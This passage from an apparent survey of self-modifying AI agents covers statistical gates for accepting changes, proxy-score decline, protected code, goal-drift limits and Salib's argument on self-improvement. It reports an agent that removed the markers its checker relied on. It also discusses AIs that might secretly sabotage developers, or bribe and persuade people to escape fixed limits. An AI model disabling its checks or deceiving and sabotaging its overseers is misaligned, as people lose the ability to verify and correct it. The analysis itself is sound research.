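The guarantee requires a protected layer that no candidate can change. It includes the code that runs the tests, the test data and the record of the remaining error budget. If this layer had included the markers in the hallucination experiment, agent 114 couldn't have removed them. But a system with a protected layer can't rewrite all of itself, whereas a Gödel machine can even replace its proof searcher.

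### How TRUST works

A system that must almost never make a mistake may reject many useful changes. Gao and colleagues instead limit the share of accepted changes that are bad. Their gate, TRUST (Trustworthy Recursive Updates with Statistical Testing), adapts the false discovery rate, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995 to control errors in research that tests many hypotheses.

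Let Δ be the candidate's true score minus the current agent's. The designers choose a loss tolerance, ε, and regard a change as unacceptable if Δ ≤ −ε. The false evolution rate (FER) is the expected share of unacceptable changes among those the gate accepts:

FER = *E*[ unacceptable changes accepted / all changes accepted ]

The share is 0.1 for a run that accepts ten changes, one of them unacceptable, and 0 for a run that accepts none. TRUST keeps the average share over possible runs at or below a budget, *q*. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues set *q* to 0.30 and ε to 0.10, which guarantees that, on average, no more than 30% of a run's accepted changes lower the score by 10 percentage points or more.

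TRUST measures evidence with an e-value, which works like a gambler's capital. The gambler starts each round with 1. On each task, the gambler bets that the candidate is not unacceptably worse than the current agent. If it is unacceptably worse, the odds are never in the gambler's favour, so the expected capital never rises above 1, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. TRUST can therefore check the capital after every task and accept the candidate as soon as it reaches 1/α. In many ordinary statistical tests, checking repeatedly and stopping at a favourable moment would increase the error rate.

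On each task, let *D* be the candidate's score minus the current agent's. It lies between −1 and 1, and *Y* = (1 + *D*)/2 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. After each task, TRUST multiplies the capital by

1 + η(*Y* − *u*)/*u*

Here η is the fraction of the capital at stake, and *u* is the average value of *Y* that the candidate has to beat:

*u* = (1 − ε)/2 + ζβ

The first term is the average for a candidate that is exactly ε worse than the current agent. The second term corrects for reused test data, where ζ is the probability that the next task has already appeared in an earlier round and β is an allowance for how much reuse might inflate the candidate's results.

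The budget rule determines α. By default, TRUST divides what remains of *q* equally among the remaining rounds. If it has accepted *R* changes so far, then, up to a fixed maximum,

α = (this round's share of the budget) × (*R* + 1)

Past acceptances make the test easier to pass because one mistake is then a smaller share of all accepted changes. After four acceptances, an unacceptable fifth change makes up at most one fifth of the total. A 5% chance of accepting it therefore adds at most 0.05/5 = 0.01 to the false evolution rate, and TRUST deducts that amount from the budget. The deductions never exceed *q* in total, so neither can the false evolution rate.

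A language model can raise or lower a round's share of the budget after reading the candidate and the history of the run. A bad decision may waste part of the budget, but it can't increase the total.

### One round of TRUST

Suppose TRUST is in round 11 of 30 and has accepted four changes. The first ten rounds used 0.10 of the 0.30 budget, which leaves 0.20 for 20 rounds, or 0.01 each. With four acceptances, α is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, and the capital must reach 20.

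The gate can test the candidate on up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200. If 180 of the 200 have appeared before, ζ is about 0.9. With β at 0.01, *u* is 0.45 + 0.009 = 0.459. If the gambler always stakes half the capital, the possible results of a task that an agent either solves or fails are:

- If only the candidate solves the task, the capital is multiplied by 1.589.
- If both agents solve it or both fail, the capital is multiplied by 1.045.
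- If only the current agent solves it, the capital is halved.

The candidate does worse on the first task, which reduces the capital to 0.5. On the next 18 tasks it does better six times and ties twelve times, and the capital grows to 13.6. It does better again on the 20th task. The capital reaches 21.6, and TRUST accepts the candidate. In round 1, with α at 0.01, the capital would have had to reach 100. (In the experiments, TRUST averages the capital of four gamblers, who stake 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%.)

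Ties help the candidate slightly because the test only has to rule out a loss of 10 points or more. Forty ties would raise the capital to about 5.7, which is too little to accept the change here but would be enough if α were 0.18. TRUST can therefore accept a change that improves nothing, as can a system using Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem.

The tolerance also permits a slow decline. If every accepted change lowered the score by 9 points, the false evolution rate would be zero, yet ten such changes could take an agent from 95% to 5%. Wu and colleagues mention earlier research on medical software updates, where such a decline is called "bio-creep". The guarantee on the false evolution rate doesn't rule out a slow decline, but a fast one is unlikely under TRUST, because a candidate that loses 9 points looks much like one that loses 10 and would rarely pass.

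### Bad luck and reused tests

A greedy gate accepts any higher test score, even a lucky one. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, a proposed change instructed the agent to stop once its program seemed to pass a problem's first example. On 40 test tasks, four scores rose, two fell and the average increased from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the gate accepted the change. On 300 new tasks, the average fell from 75.07% to 67.00%. In one new task, the agent had to find the smallest and largest possible number of days off in a year on Mars. Its program handled the first example, a year of exactly two weeks, but ignored any days left over after the last full week.

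Reusing test tasks causes a different kind of error. In another run, an agent failed a question about a Lady Gaga remix album and saved the correct answer in its memory. When the same question came up again, it scored full marks, and the greedy gate accepted the new memory. On new questions, the memory lowered the average score from 54.55% to 48.00%, with 13 answers getting worse and none better. In one case, the word "album" in a question about a South Korean band's debut album was enough to bring up the Lady Gaga entry. This changed which sources the agent read, and it no longer saw the article that showed who had formed the band.

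This case comes from a stress test in which the agent used the same 20 questions to develop and test its changes. Its average gain on those questions reached 24.44 points. On new questions, the gain peaked at 5.06 points after the first round, and by the tenth round it was 2.15 points worse than at the start.

TRUST's correction requires stronger results when many of the tasks are old. In the worked example, the capital reached 21.6 with the correction and would have reached 27.0 without it. The guarantee holds only if β is large enough. A value of 0.01 allows for reuse inflating an unacceptable candidate's advantage on old tasks by 2 percentage points on average, and Gao and colleagues have no method for working out the right value from data. An agent that learns more from its past tests than they allowed for could exceed the error limit without anyone noticing.

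### What caution costs

Gao and colleagues compared five gates on three benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles), DROP (reading comprehension) and APPS (programming). They used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and ran each combination five times, with 30 rounds per run. Each gate could use up to 40 tasks per round, and the researchers used 300 separate tasks to measure the true effects.

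Besides TRUST and the greedy gate, they tested PACE, which limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5% for each candidate separately. They also tested two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), which use different formulas to decide whether an improvement is certain enough. The table gives averages over the six combinations. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in score from an earlier version of the agent to a later one.

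| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that were no better | Improving candidates accepted | Maximum drawdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.64 | 45.59% | 50.6% | 4.963 |
| PACE | 22.40 | 1.11% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.77 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14.3% | 0.047 |

TRUST accepted only about one in seven of the improving candidates, while the greedy gate accepted half. TRUST still finished slightly ahead overall, though the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. A gate can therefore reject most improvements without slowing the agent much, because the agent can propose another improvement later. TRUST's caution made a clearer difference to stability. The reported averages and standard errors imply that all of its bad acceptances came from two of its 30 runs.

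The strict gates did badly largely because 40 tasks are too little evidence. The formula in Wu and colleagues' paper implies that the Hoeffding version would need an observed gain of about 32 points in the first round and 52 in the last, even with the 50% error budget that Gao and colleagues gave it. Wu and colleagues used 25,000 comparisons for each decision about their image classifier. The comparison of gates shows the drawback of strictness when tests are small, but not how a strict gate would do with enough data.

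TRUST depends on its tolerance for the same reason. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, it accepted no changes when Gao and colleagues set the tolerance to 0. The final gain was 4.87 points with a tolerance of 0.05 and 11.58 with 0.10. With 0.15, the gain was almost unchanged at 11.59, but 57.68% of accepted changes were no better than the versions they replaced. Designers would have to find a good tolerance for each task, and a poor one can either prevent progress or remove the protection against changes that don't help.

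The starting agents also had deliberate flaws. For example, the HotpotQA agent's instructions were to answer every question with the first title on the page and ignore everything else. A gate could therefore improve the agents a lot by accepting only a few obvious repairs. An agent without such flaws would have to find smaller improvements, which are much harder to distinguish from luck.

### When every accepted change makes the agent worse

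More test data can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues prove this with a series of programs in which every change raises the proxy score and lowers the true score (Proposition 2).

There are *n* = 2*k* tasks, numbered from 0, and the right answer to each is 1. The true score counts the tasks a program eventually answers correctly. The proxy score counts only correct answers that arrive within *T* steps. Program *p<sub>i</sub>*, for *i* from 0 to *k*, works as follows:

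- On the first *i* tasks, it answers 1 immediately.
- On the last *i* tasks, it answers 0, which is wrong.
- On the *n* − 2*i* tasks in between, it waits for *T* + 1 steps and then answers 1.

The program gives *i* fast correct answers, so its proxy score is *i*. Adding the *n* − 2*i* slow ones gives a true score of *n* − *i*. Each change from *p<sub>i</sub>* to *p*<sub>*i*+1</sub> therefore raises the proxy score by 1 and lowers the true score by 1. Over the whole series, the proxy score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. With *k* = 3, there are six tasks:

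| Program | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*<sub>0</sub> | none | 0 to 5 | none | 0 | 6 |
| *p*<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 1 to 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| *p*<sub>2</sub> | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| *p*<sub>3</sub> | 0, 1, 2 | none | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |

Each change speeds up one answer and spoils another. The gate's score reflects the faster answer but not the loss, because the spoiled answer already arrived too late to count. This can happen without any candidate predicting or deceiving the gate. An error budget doesn't prevent it, because every acceptance is correct by the gate's score. Even a gate that tests all six tasks and makes no statistical mistakes will accept the whole series.

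As a remedy, Moser and colleagues suggest an occasional test with a longer time limit. If the limit is long enough to include the slow answers, the four programs score 6, 5, 4 and 3, which makes the decline obvious. An agent that had kept its earlier versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, could then go back to *p*<sub>0</sub>.

The remedy works in this example because the designers know that the missing information concerns time. In general, they may not know how long the test needs to be, and a longer test can't reveal a loss that the score doesn't measure, such as rudeness to customers. Moser and colleagues also leave open how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of longer tests. The proposition shows that such a decline is possible, but not that it is common. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on other benchmarks suggest that a proxy can guide an agent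 toward real improvements for at least 80 rounds.

### Optimality and goals

These gates certify scores, so they can't show that a change is optimal or that it preserves the agent's goals. A certificate compares the candidate only with the current agent. Wu and colleagues point out that it also omits what the agent might gain by waiting, which Schmidhuber's target theorem includes.

Accepting an improvement can therefore lead to a worse result. In one of Gao and colleagues' HotpotQA runs, the second candidate would have improved the agent but kept the instruction to use only the first title. The language model that helps TRUST set its threshold detected this and reduced the candidate's share of the budget, and TRUST rejected the candidate. A version of TRUST without the language model accepted it on the same evidence. The version with the language model later found a larger improvement and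 finished with a score of 47.22%, compared with 43.95% for the version without it.

Random tests can also miss a change in goals. Suppose a successor solves slightly more tasks than its predecessor but deletes the user's files once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 25,000 tasks has about a 78% chance of including no deletions. Even if one occurred, it would hardly affect the average. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses.

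Zhang and colleagues recognise that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make an agent less safe with each generation. They suggest adding safety to the evaluation, so that the agent improves at that too. This would help with whatever the evaluation measures well, but agent 114 earned its perfect score on a measure intended to make agents more honest. They also suggest building in a part that the agent can't modify, which would evaluate the rest and could shut the agent down.

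## The view that an agent should change little or not at all

If an agent can't modify the part that evaluates it, nobody has to judge proposed changes to that part. Designers can extend this idea by protecting other code, or by limiting how fast the agent's goals change or how complex the agent becomes. The agent might also have its own reasons not to improve itself. These restraints all give up some improvements, as strict statistical gates do, to reduce the risk of losing something important.

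### Code that the agent may not modify

An old proposal from online forums is to mark some of the agent's code as off limits, such as its goals and its rules for accepting changes, and let the agent rewrite the rest. The agent then doesn't need to prove that a rewrite leaves the protected code alone. Engineers can store that code on a read-only chip, so that the protection doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

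The reply was that learning and delegation already blur the boundary. Suppose a customer-service agent has a protected instruction to help customers, and a learned model decides what counts as help. If the model learns from customers' ratings that flattery counts, the agent will start flattering customers even though its instruction hasn't changed. The agent could also write a second program without the instruction and pass its work to it. A rule against modifying its own code wouldn't prevent this, and banning it from writing programs at all would rule out a lot of useful work.

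Protecting a goal therefore takes more than protecting the text that states it. But some protection seems hard to avoid, because without it an agent can disable its own checker, as agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel tried to work out how little of an agent designers would have to protect. Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, calls a system "steadfast" if it pursues the same goals over a long period. He later named his design GOLEM and broadened the definition, so that a steadfast system either pursues its original goals or ceases to act. The design has seven components:

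- The Goal Evaluator, which is outside the rest of the system, scores possible futures by how well they achieve the goal. The description of a future includes the state of the system's own programs.
- The Historical Repository stores the system's past states and actions, along with information about its surroundings.
- The Operating Program controls what the system does.
- The Predictor estimates how likely a candidate Operating Program is to lead to each possible future.
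- The Tester rates candidate Predictors by how well they would have predicted the events in the Historical Repository.
- The Searcher looks for better programs.
- The Metaprogram uses the Searcher to find better Operating Programs, Predictors and Searchers, and divides computing time among these tasks.

The Tester and the Metaprogram are fixed. The system can replace its Operating Program, Predictor and Searcher, which could contain nearly all of its intelligence.

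Suppose the system runs a city's buses. One candidate Operating Program has an 80% chance of leading to a future that the Goal Evaluator scores at 9 and a 20% chance of one it scores at 4, which averages 8. Another has equal chances of a 10 and a 5, which averages 7.5, so the Metaprogram chooses the first. A third candidate would replace the Goal Evaluator with one that gives every future the highest score. Goertzel includes preserving the overall design among the system's goals, so the present Goal Evaluator gives a future with that replacement a low score, and the Metaprogram rejects the candidate.

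Goertzel conjectured that such a system would provably keep its design if the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He started a proof but didn't publish one. When a reader asked how the design related to the Gödel machine, he answered that a Gödel machine is obviously infeasible, whereas this system could use ordinary, imperfect search methods. He added that it wasn't clear what assumptions about those methods would be needed to prove anything interesting.

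The Metaprogram rejects the third candidate only if the Predictor predicts the tampering, which also seems to be a strong assumption. The Tester chooses Predictors by their success on past events, and if no program has ever replaced the Goal Evaluator, the records contain no example of it. A Predictor could have an excellent record and still miss the first attempt.

If designers built the Goal Evaluator in the same way as the rest of the system, it would need its own Goal Evaluator, and so on. Goertzel accepted that the series must end with something else, such as a person, fixed code or a summary of what people collectively want. He thought preserving a formally defined goal was probably not very hard if designers restricted self-modification a little. He thought it was harder to update the goal as the world changes while keeping its original spirit.

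Steadfastness is easier to achieve than goal stability because an agent that can no longer confirm its goals can shut down instead of guessing. Shutting down is sensible for a customer-service agent but dangerous for an agent that controls a dam during a flood.

By 2024 Goertzel had come to oppose protecting parts of an AI from change. He expected an AI at or above human level to use its adaptable parts to work around the fixed ones. He thought it could also persuade, bribe or bargain with people who had access to the "unchangeable" code. He had similar doubts about using one AI to guard another, since the guardian would need suitable motives too. His objection is convincing for a system that wants to escape its limits, but less convincing for one whose goals include keeping them, a design he had proposed in 2010.

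### Limits on how fast goals change

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposes limiting goal change by giving the agent a metagoal, which is a goal about how it manages its other goals. The agent spends most of its time on its ordinary goals and some of it on making each change to them smaller than the last.

Let *G*(*t*) be the agent's goals at time *t*, let *N* be a fixed interval, and let *d* measure how different two sets of goals are. The metagoal is to choose self-modifications so that

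*d*(*G*(*t* + *N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* · *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t* − *N*))

for some number *c* below 1. If the first change measures 0.1 and each later change is at most half the one before, the total drift can't exceed

0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2

If each change to an agent's goals is at most *c* times the size of the one before, where *c* is less than 1, the agent can modify itself forever and its goals will never drift further than the first change divided by 1 − *c*. For a first change of 0.1, that limit is 0.2 when *c* is 0.5, 1 when *c* is 0.9, and 10 when *c* is 0.99. A large first change can also do serious damage before the shrinking has any effect.

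Goertzel bases his argument on the Contraction Mapping Theorem. Suppose a rule *F* takes each point in a space to a point in the same space, and always shrinks the distance between two points to at most *c* times what it was, where *c* is a fixed number below 1. If the space has no gaps, the theorem guarantees that *F* leaves exactly one point where it is, and that applying *F* repeatedly from any start leads toward this fixed point. For example, let *F* halve a number and add 1. Starting from 10 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, while starting from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. Both sequences approach 2.

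In Goertzel's model, the points are probability distributions over the agent's possible states, including its goals, and *F* gives the distribution one period later. He argues that the metagoal makes *F* a contraction on average, so the agent settles into a stable pattern.

This doesn't follow from the metagoal, which compares an agent only with its own past. Two agents whose goals start at 0 and 10 on some scale could each move up by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025, and so on. Both would satisfy the metagoal with *c* at 0.6, but they would end near 0.2 and 10.2, as far apart as when they began. A true contraction would also be undesirable, because it would eventually lead both agents to the same goals even though their designers had asked for different ones. Changes that shrink as the metagoal requires protect the original goals because their sum is limited, and showing this doesn't require the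 theorem.

The argument for stability does need the changes to shrink, and adopting the metagoal doesn't guarantee that. Goertzel lists several ways it could fail. The agent might spend too little effort on the metagoal, or find a way around it as the agent becomes more complex. A chaotic environment might disturb the agent's goals faster than the agent can steady them, and a rare shock might undo years of stability. The measure *d* might also miss an important difference, such as the one between solving customers' problems and pleasing them. Goertzel aims only to make goal stability more likely, and he describes his mathematics as a sketch.

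He expects random disturbances to keep the changes from shrinking to zero, so they settle at a small, steady size. He considers this acceptable, but small changes can add up. Suppose each change is half the last one plus 0.01 from new disturbances. The changes then settle at about 0.02 per period. After 1,000 periods, the total drift is about 20 if they all go in the same direction and typically about 0.6 if their directions are random, both well above 0.2.

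Goertzel compares the agent to a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring moving through oil, and writes that the metagoal prevents unlimited drift. But the oil only slows the weight, while the spring brings it back. Like the oil, the metagoal slows change but doesn't pull the agent back toward its original goals. A metagoal that also penalised distance from those goals would pull it back, although the agent would have to keep a record of them and continue to interpret that record correctly.

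In more flexible versions, the agent can also revise the metagoal and the measure *d*, as long as those revisions shrink too. But shrinking revisions can still remove honesty from *d*. Suppose *d* gives honesty a weight of 1, and the agent lowers the weight by 0.6, then 0.3, then 0.1. Each revision is at most half the previous one, yet the weight is now zero. The agent could then become completely dishonest, and *d* would not measure the change.

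Goertzel proposes "moderated goal evolution" as an alternative to goal stability. Goals may keep changing at a limited pace, since fixed goals can become outdated. Bob Mottram, a reader of the 2010 post, argued that systems with inflexible goals eventually go extinct, because any goal more specific than survival will break down in a changing world. Goertzel tended to agree about the long run but thought stability was still worth pursuing in the medium term.

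Under moderated evolution, the designers set a target for how much the agent's goals could plausibly vary in each period, and the agent moves the actual figure toward that target step by step. If the target is 0.05 and the goals could now vary by 0.25, the agent might halve the distance to the target each time, so that the possible variation falls to 0.15, then 0.10, then 0.075. As Goertzel defines it, the metagoal also applies below the target, so an agent whose goals could vary by only 0.01 should allow more variation.

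Limiting how fast an agent's goals change doesn't limit how far they can eventually move. At 0.05 a year, they can move by 5 in a century, and Goertzel accepts that they may evolve "radically and unpredictably". Gradual change gives people time to notice and respond, but this helps only while they can still understand the agent's goals and correct them.

Goertzel also describes a more demanding method for agents with plenty of computing power. Such an agent would simulate many possible versions of itself and choose one whose goals change no more than is permitted. It could do this only if it remained simple enough for its own simulations to predict, so he expects the method to encourage self-understanding.

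In practice, he favours a mixture of these metagoals. The agent would let its goals evolve when that was safe and keep them steady when it was uncertain. It could relax these limits if its goals remained badly unsatisfied for a long time, or if its survival or growth seemed impossible. That exception is risky because an agent that kept failing at a difficult goal, such as curing a disease, could switch to an easier one even if the original goal was still right.

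### Limits on complexity

An agent that modifies itself can also lose its ability to learn reliably. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) conclude that self-modifications preserve the standard guarantees of learning theory if they keep capacity within a limit. Capacity is a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit.

They measure capacity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. For example, one family consists of rules that answer "yes" above some temperature and "no" below it. Changing the threshold can produce either answer for a single reading, but it can't produce "yes" for the lower of two readings and "no" for the higher, so the family's capacity is 1. A table with a separate entry for each of 100 inputs can give any combination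 of answers, so its capacity is 100.

High capacity makes a good fit less informative. A table that can match any 100 answers will match 100 random ones, so its success on those examples says nothing about others. Learning theory avoids this problem by requiring enough data for the family's capacity. If the capacity is at most *K* and the agent has *m* independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the family has a measured error within

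*C* √((*K* + ln(1/δ)) / *m*)

of its true error, where *C* is a constant. The agent can then choose the model with the lowest measured error and know that it is close to the best in the family. This holds for any distribution of examples, as long as the distribution stays the same. When *K* is large, doubling it requires about twice as much data for the same accuracy.

Self-modification can change the family itself. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if and only if the set of all models the agent could reach under its rules for accepting changes has finite capacity. The formula then applies to every model the agent might become.

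The other half of the proof covers the case where capacity has no limit. For any amount of data, the reachable models can then label some much larger set of examples in every possible way. Suppose that set contains 200 yes-or-no questions and a coin toss decides each answer. An agent that has seen 100 of the answers knows nothing about the other 100, so it gets 50 of them wrong on average. Its error rate over the whole set therefore averages at least 25%, even though one of the reachable models answers all 200 correctly. With more data, the same argument works for a larger set, so no amount of data is enough for every distribution.

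The limit on capacity must apply to all the reachable models combined. A single fixed model has a capacity of 0 because it can label each example in only one way. But an agent that could switch to any of infinitely many fixed models might match every possible set of answers. The first version of the paper limited the capacity of each family of models the agent could adopt. The revised version, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, corrects this by limiting the capacity of all the families combined.

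Wang and colleagues also show how an agent's capacity could grow past any limit. Suppose the agent's utility function includes a bonus for capacity, and it can always find a change that adds capacity without fitting the present data worse. Each such change raises its utility, so it never stops accepting them. Few designers would reward capacity directly, but the main theorem applies even without the bonus, to any agent whose rules for accepting changes allow unlimited growth.

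Their remedy is a rule called Two-Gate. Before looking at the validation data, the designers choose a family of models with capacity at most *K*. The agent may accept a change only if the new models belong to that family and the measured error on the validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest expected gap between measured and true error, and τ is the smallest true improvement worth having. The measured errors of the old and new models can each be wrong by up to ε, which accounts for at most 2ε of the drop, so the true improvement is at least τ.

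With ε at 0.02 and τ at 0.01, the measured error has to fall by 5 percentage points. If the agent starts with a true error of 30% and the best model in the family has 10%, it can accept at most 20 changes, because each one lowers the true error by at least one point. The rule limits the number of self-modifications as well as their complexity. The agent can also reuse the same validation data for every change, because ε covers every model in the family at once, whereas TRUST needs a separate allowance for reused tasks.

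Wang and colleagues suggest raising the limit as the agent collects more data, in proportion to the square root of the number of examples. If the limit is 100 with 10,000 examples, it becomes 1,000 with a million. The agent can then use models ten times as complex, and the guarantee still becomes more accurate because the data have grown a hundredfold.

The first version of the paper reports small numerical experiments. One agent followed Two-Gate, accepted a few early changes and then stopped. Another continued to add capacity, and its performance on new data got worse. The first agent's final test loss was 0.350, about 14% lower than the second's 0.409. That comparison can't separate the effect of the capacity limit from the effect of the validation test. In a second experiment, the models stayed the same but the agents trained for different lengths of time. The one that stopped at a preset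 amount of training had a smaller gap between its results on training data and on new data. The revised version omits the experiments, so the case for the limit rests mainly on the theorem.

An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn. Large neural networks often do well on new data even though worst-case formulas can't explain why. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they argue that an agent that keeps adding capacity shouldn't rely on such luck indefinitely. That is reasonable advice for high-stakes uses, but it doesn't support the warning in the paper's first version that self-modification can "irreversibly" destroy learnability, since an agent that keeps a copy of itself from before a change can return to it.

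The line between finite and infinite capacity also matters less for real machines. Labelling *n* examples in every possible way takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> different models, so if every possible version of an agent fits in a terabyte, or eight trillion bits, its capacity is at most about eight trillion. Every real agent therefore satisfies the theorem's condition. But a guarantee that needs trillions of examples is of little use, so designers would have to limit capacity according to how much data they have.

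A capacity limit can keep an agent's measured errors close to its true ones, but it doesn't preserve the agent's goals, since even a very simple model can pursue a different goal from its predecessor. Wang and colleagues note that the limit works only if the agent can't modify the gate, or if every permitted change to the gate keeps the same limit.

### Not improving at all

Many writers on AI risk assume that a capable agent will improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that their accounts also give the agent a reason not to. If people can't ensure that a more capable AI will share their goals, an AI may be unable to ensure that a more capable successor will share its own. The successor could then become a powerful competitor. Salib uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would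 behave, without assuming that it has feelings.

He takes an AI whose developers rewarded it for making paper clips and considers several ways it might improve itself:

- It could build a more capable AI with a different task, such as collecting steel. That AI might dismantle the first one for its metal.
- It could copy its own goal into the new AI. But if the goal is "maximise the paper clips *I* make", the two would compete for resources.
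- It could train the new AI with the very same reward function, or retrain itself. The result might still learn a different goal from the rewards.

The last problem, called goal misgeneralisation, is central to his argument. In an experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The AI learned to value keys as well as chests, and when the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless.

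The paper-clip maker might similarly have learned to value bending metal, because bending metal earned its rewards. A more capable successor might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster and learn to value casting. The successor would score higher on the original reward because it would make more paper clips, but it would fail at the first AI's own goal of bending metal. The first AI couldn't simply copy that goal into the successor, because learned goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

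The AI could improve itself in safer ways, such as running on faster hardware or making exact copies of itself. Salib replies that a much faster mind might develop new priorities, and that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. These replies are weaker than the argument about retraining. Agents that rewrite their harness but leave the model's weights frozen also avoid most of the problem, since any goals in the weights stay the same.

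Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk in doing so, and to align a successor with its own goals. The table lists the six possible orders, with his initial ratings of the danger to people.

| First | Second | Third | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve | Recognise risk | Align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align successors | Moderate |
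| Improve | Align | Recognise risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise risk | Improve | Align | Waits until it can align successors | Low |
| Recognise risk | Align | Improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align | Recognise risk | Improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align | Improve | Recognise risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely, because he expects easier abilities to arrive first. To recognise the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement requires that understanding plus expertise in machine learning. Alignment seems harder still, since there are probably many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and aligned one. He adds that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state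 of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

He argues that if alignment did come first, it would have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they could expect to solve alignment soon, and those orders would be less dangerous than they look.

He therefore predicted that progress would level off once AI reached roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could decide. They would understand the danger and wait until they had solved alignment, which would give people a chance to solve it first.

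The argument gives an AI a reason for caution, but other reasons may outweigh it. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of achieving its goal as it is. A more capable successor would have a 50% chance of sharing the goal and, if it did, an 80% chance of achieving it. Building the successor raises the chance of success to 40%, so an AI that cared only about the goal would build it. It would refuse only if it were already likely to succeed or if a hostile successor were especially likely.

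An AI that wants only to finish its current task doesn't care what its successor will want. If that task is to build the most capable AI it can, refusing to build one would defeat its goal. Salib excludes systems with no model of their own goals, which he treats as tools and not as self-improving agents. He warns that people could use such tools to improve AI, and that this would be a serious danger. But his exclusion doesn't cover an agent that understands its goals and doesn't want them to survive.

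Competition could also lead a cautious AI to modify itself. If it expects a rival to build a more powerful system anyway, holding back may only ensure that the rival achieves its goals instead. People face the same problem, and recognising a risk does not always stop them from taking it. In 2023, the heads of three leading AI laboratories signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies continued to develop more capable systems.

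Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do. They might be able to inspect each other's code, predict the choices of exact copies, or coordinate easily because only a few of them could improve themselves. Inspecting code would help only if they could interpret it, which he admits may be hard. Developers would also build more systems capable of improving themselves.

He suggests that the AIs might then stop the developers too, by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or producing misleading results. He thinks this could keep people from building a dangerous superintelligence. But an AI that secretly sabotages its developers' work is already outside their control, and the same sabotage could ruin the alignment research that the pause was supposed to allow.

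The most immediate difficulty for Salib's forecast, as he recognises, is that developers can make AI more capable whether or not existing models would choose it. They are also likely to stop running a model once they have a better one, so a model that refused to help would gain little for its own goals unless it could also stop its developers. When Salib wrote, he judged that GPT-4 was not yet very good at machine-learning research. By Anthropic's own count, Claude now leads part of the company's AI research. A model in that position contributes to its successor one assigned task at a time, without ever having to decide whether the successor should exist.

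## Whether uncertainty about the best change leads to instability

An agent that can't verify that it has found the best change to itself can still have a good reason to stop changing, because the next change may not be worth the risk. Whether its goals survive depends on how it judges the changes it makes before it stops.

### When to stop changing

Suppose an agent can make a series of changes that add 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on to its lifetime score. Each change also has a 1% chance of causing a fault that subtracts 100 points, an average loss of 1 point per change. The first three changes are therefore worth 7, 3 and 1 points on average. The fourth is worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to make or avoid it, and the fifth loses half a point.

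An agent that stops after three changes can expect to gain 11. It doesn't need to know what its best possible version would be, or whether one exists. The chance of at least one fault would approach certainty if the agent never stopped, but it is about 3% over three changes.

The agent also has to consider what further changes a change might reveal. Even a small chance that the fourth change would reveal a fifth worth 20 would justify making the fourth, since it loses nothing on average. Uncertainty about the best version can therefore be a reason for the agent to keep changing itself, but only while the possible gain is worth the risk.

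Misjudging the risk harms some agents much more than others. An agent that estimates the risk at 5% makes only the first change and gains 7 instead of 11. An agent that estimates it at 0.1% makes seven changes, and the last three lower its expected gain from 11 to about 8.9. An agent that believes there is no risk never stops making changes, and by the sixteenth its expected losses exceed its total gains.

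Overestimating gains can also keep an agent changing itself forever. Suppose it has run out of useful changes, but its tests are so noisy that one candidate in a hundred seems to add 2 points. If it tests a hundred candidates at a time and picks the best, it will keep finding changes that look worthwhile, and each will leave it a point worse off on average. The greedy gate in Gao and colleagues' experiments made this kind of mistake when it accepted candidates that had scored well by chance.

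An agent may also stop because it can't find a better version of itself nearby, even though better ones exist further away. niplav's *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* simulates this with a grid in which each point stands for a program and has a number for its intelligence. The numbers rise and fall like hills. At each step, the agent moves to the best neighbouring point, searches a region around it and becomes the best program it finds. A more intelligent agent searches a larger region.

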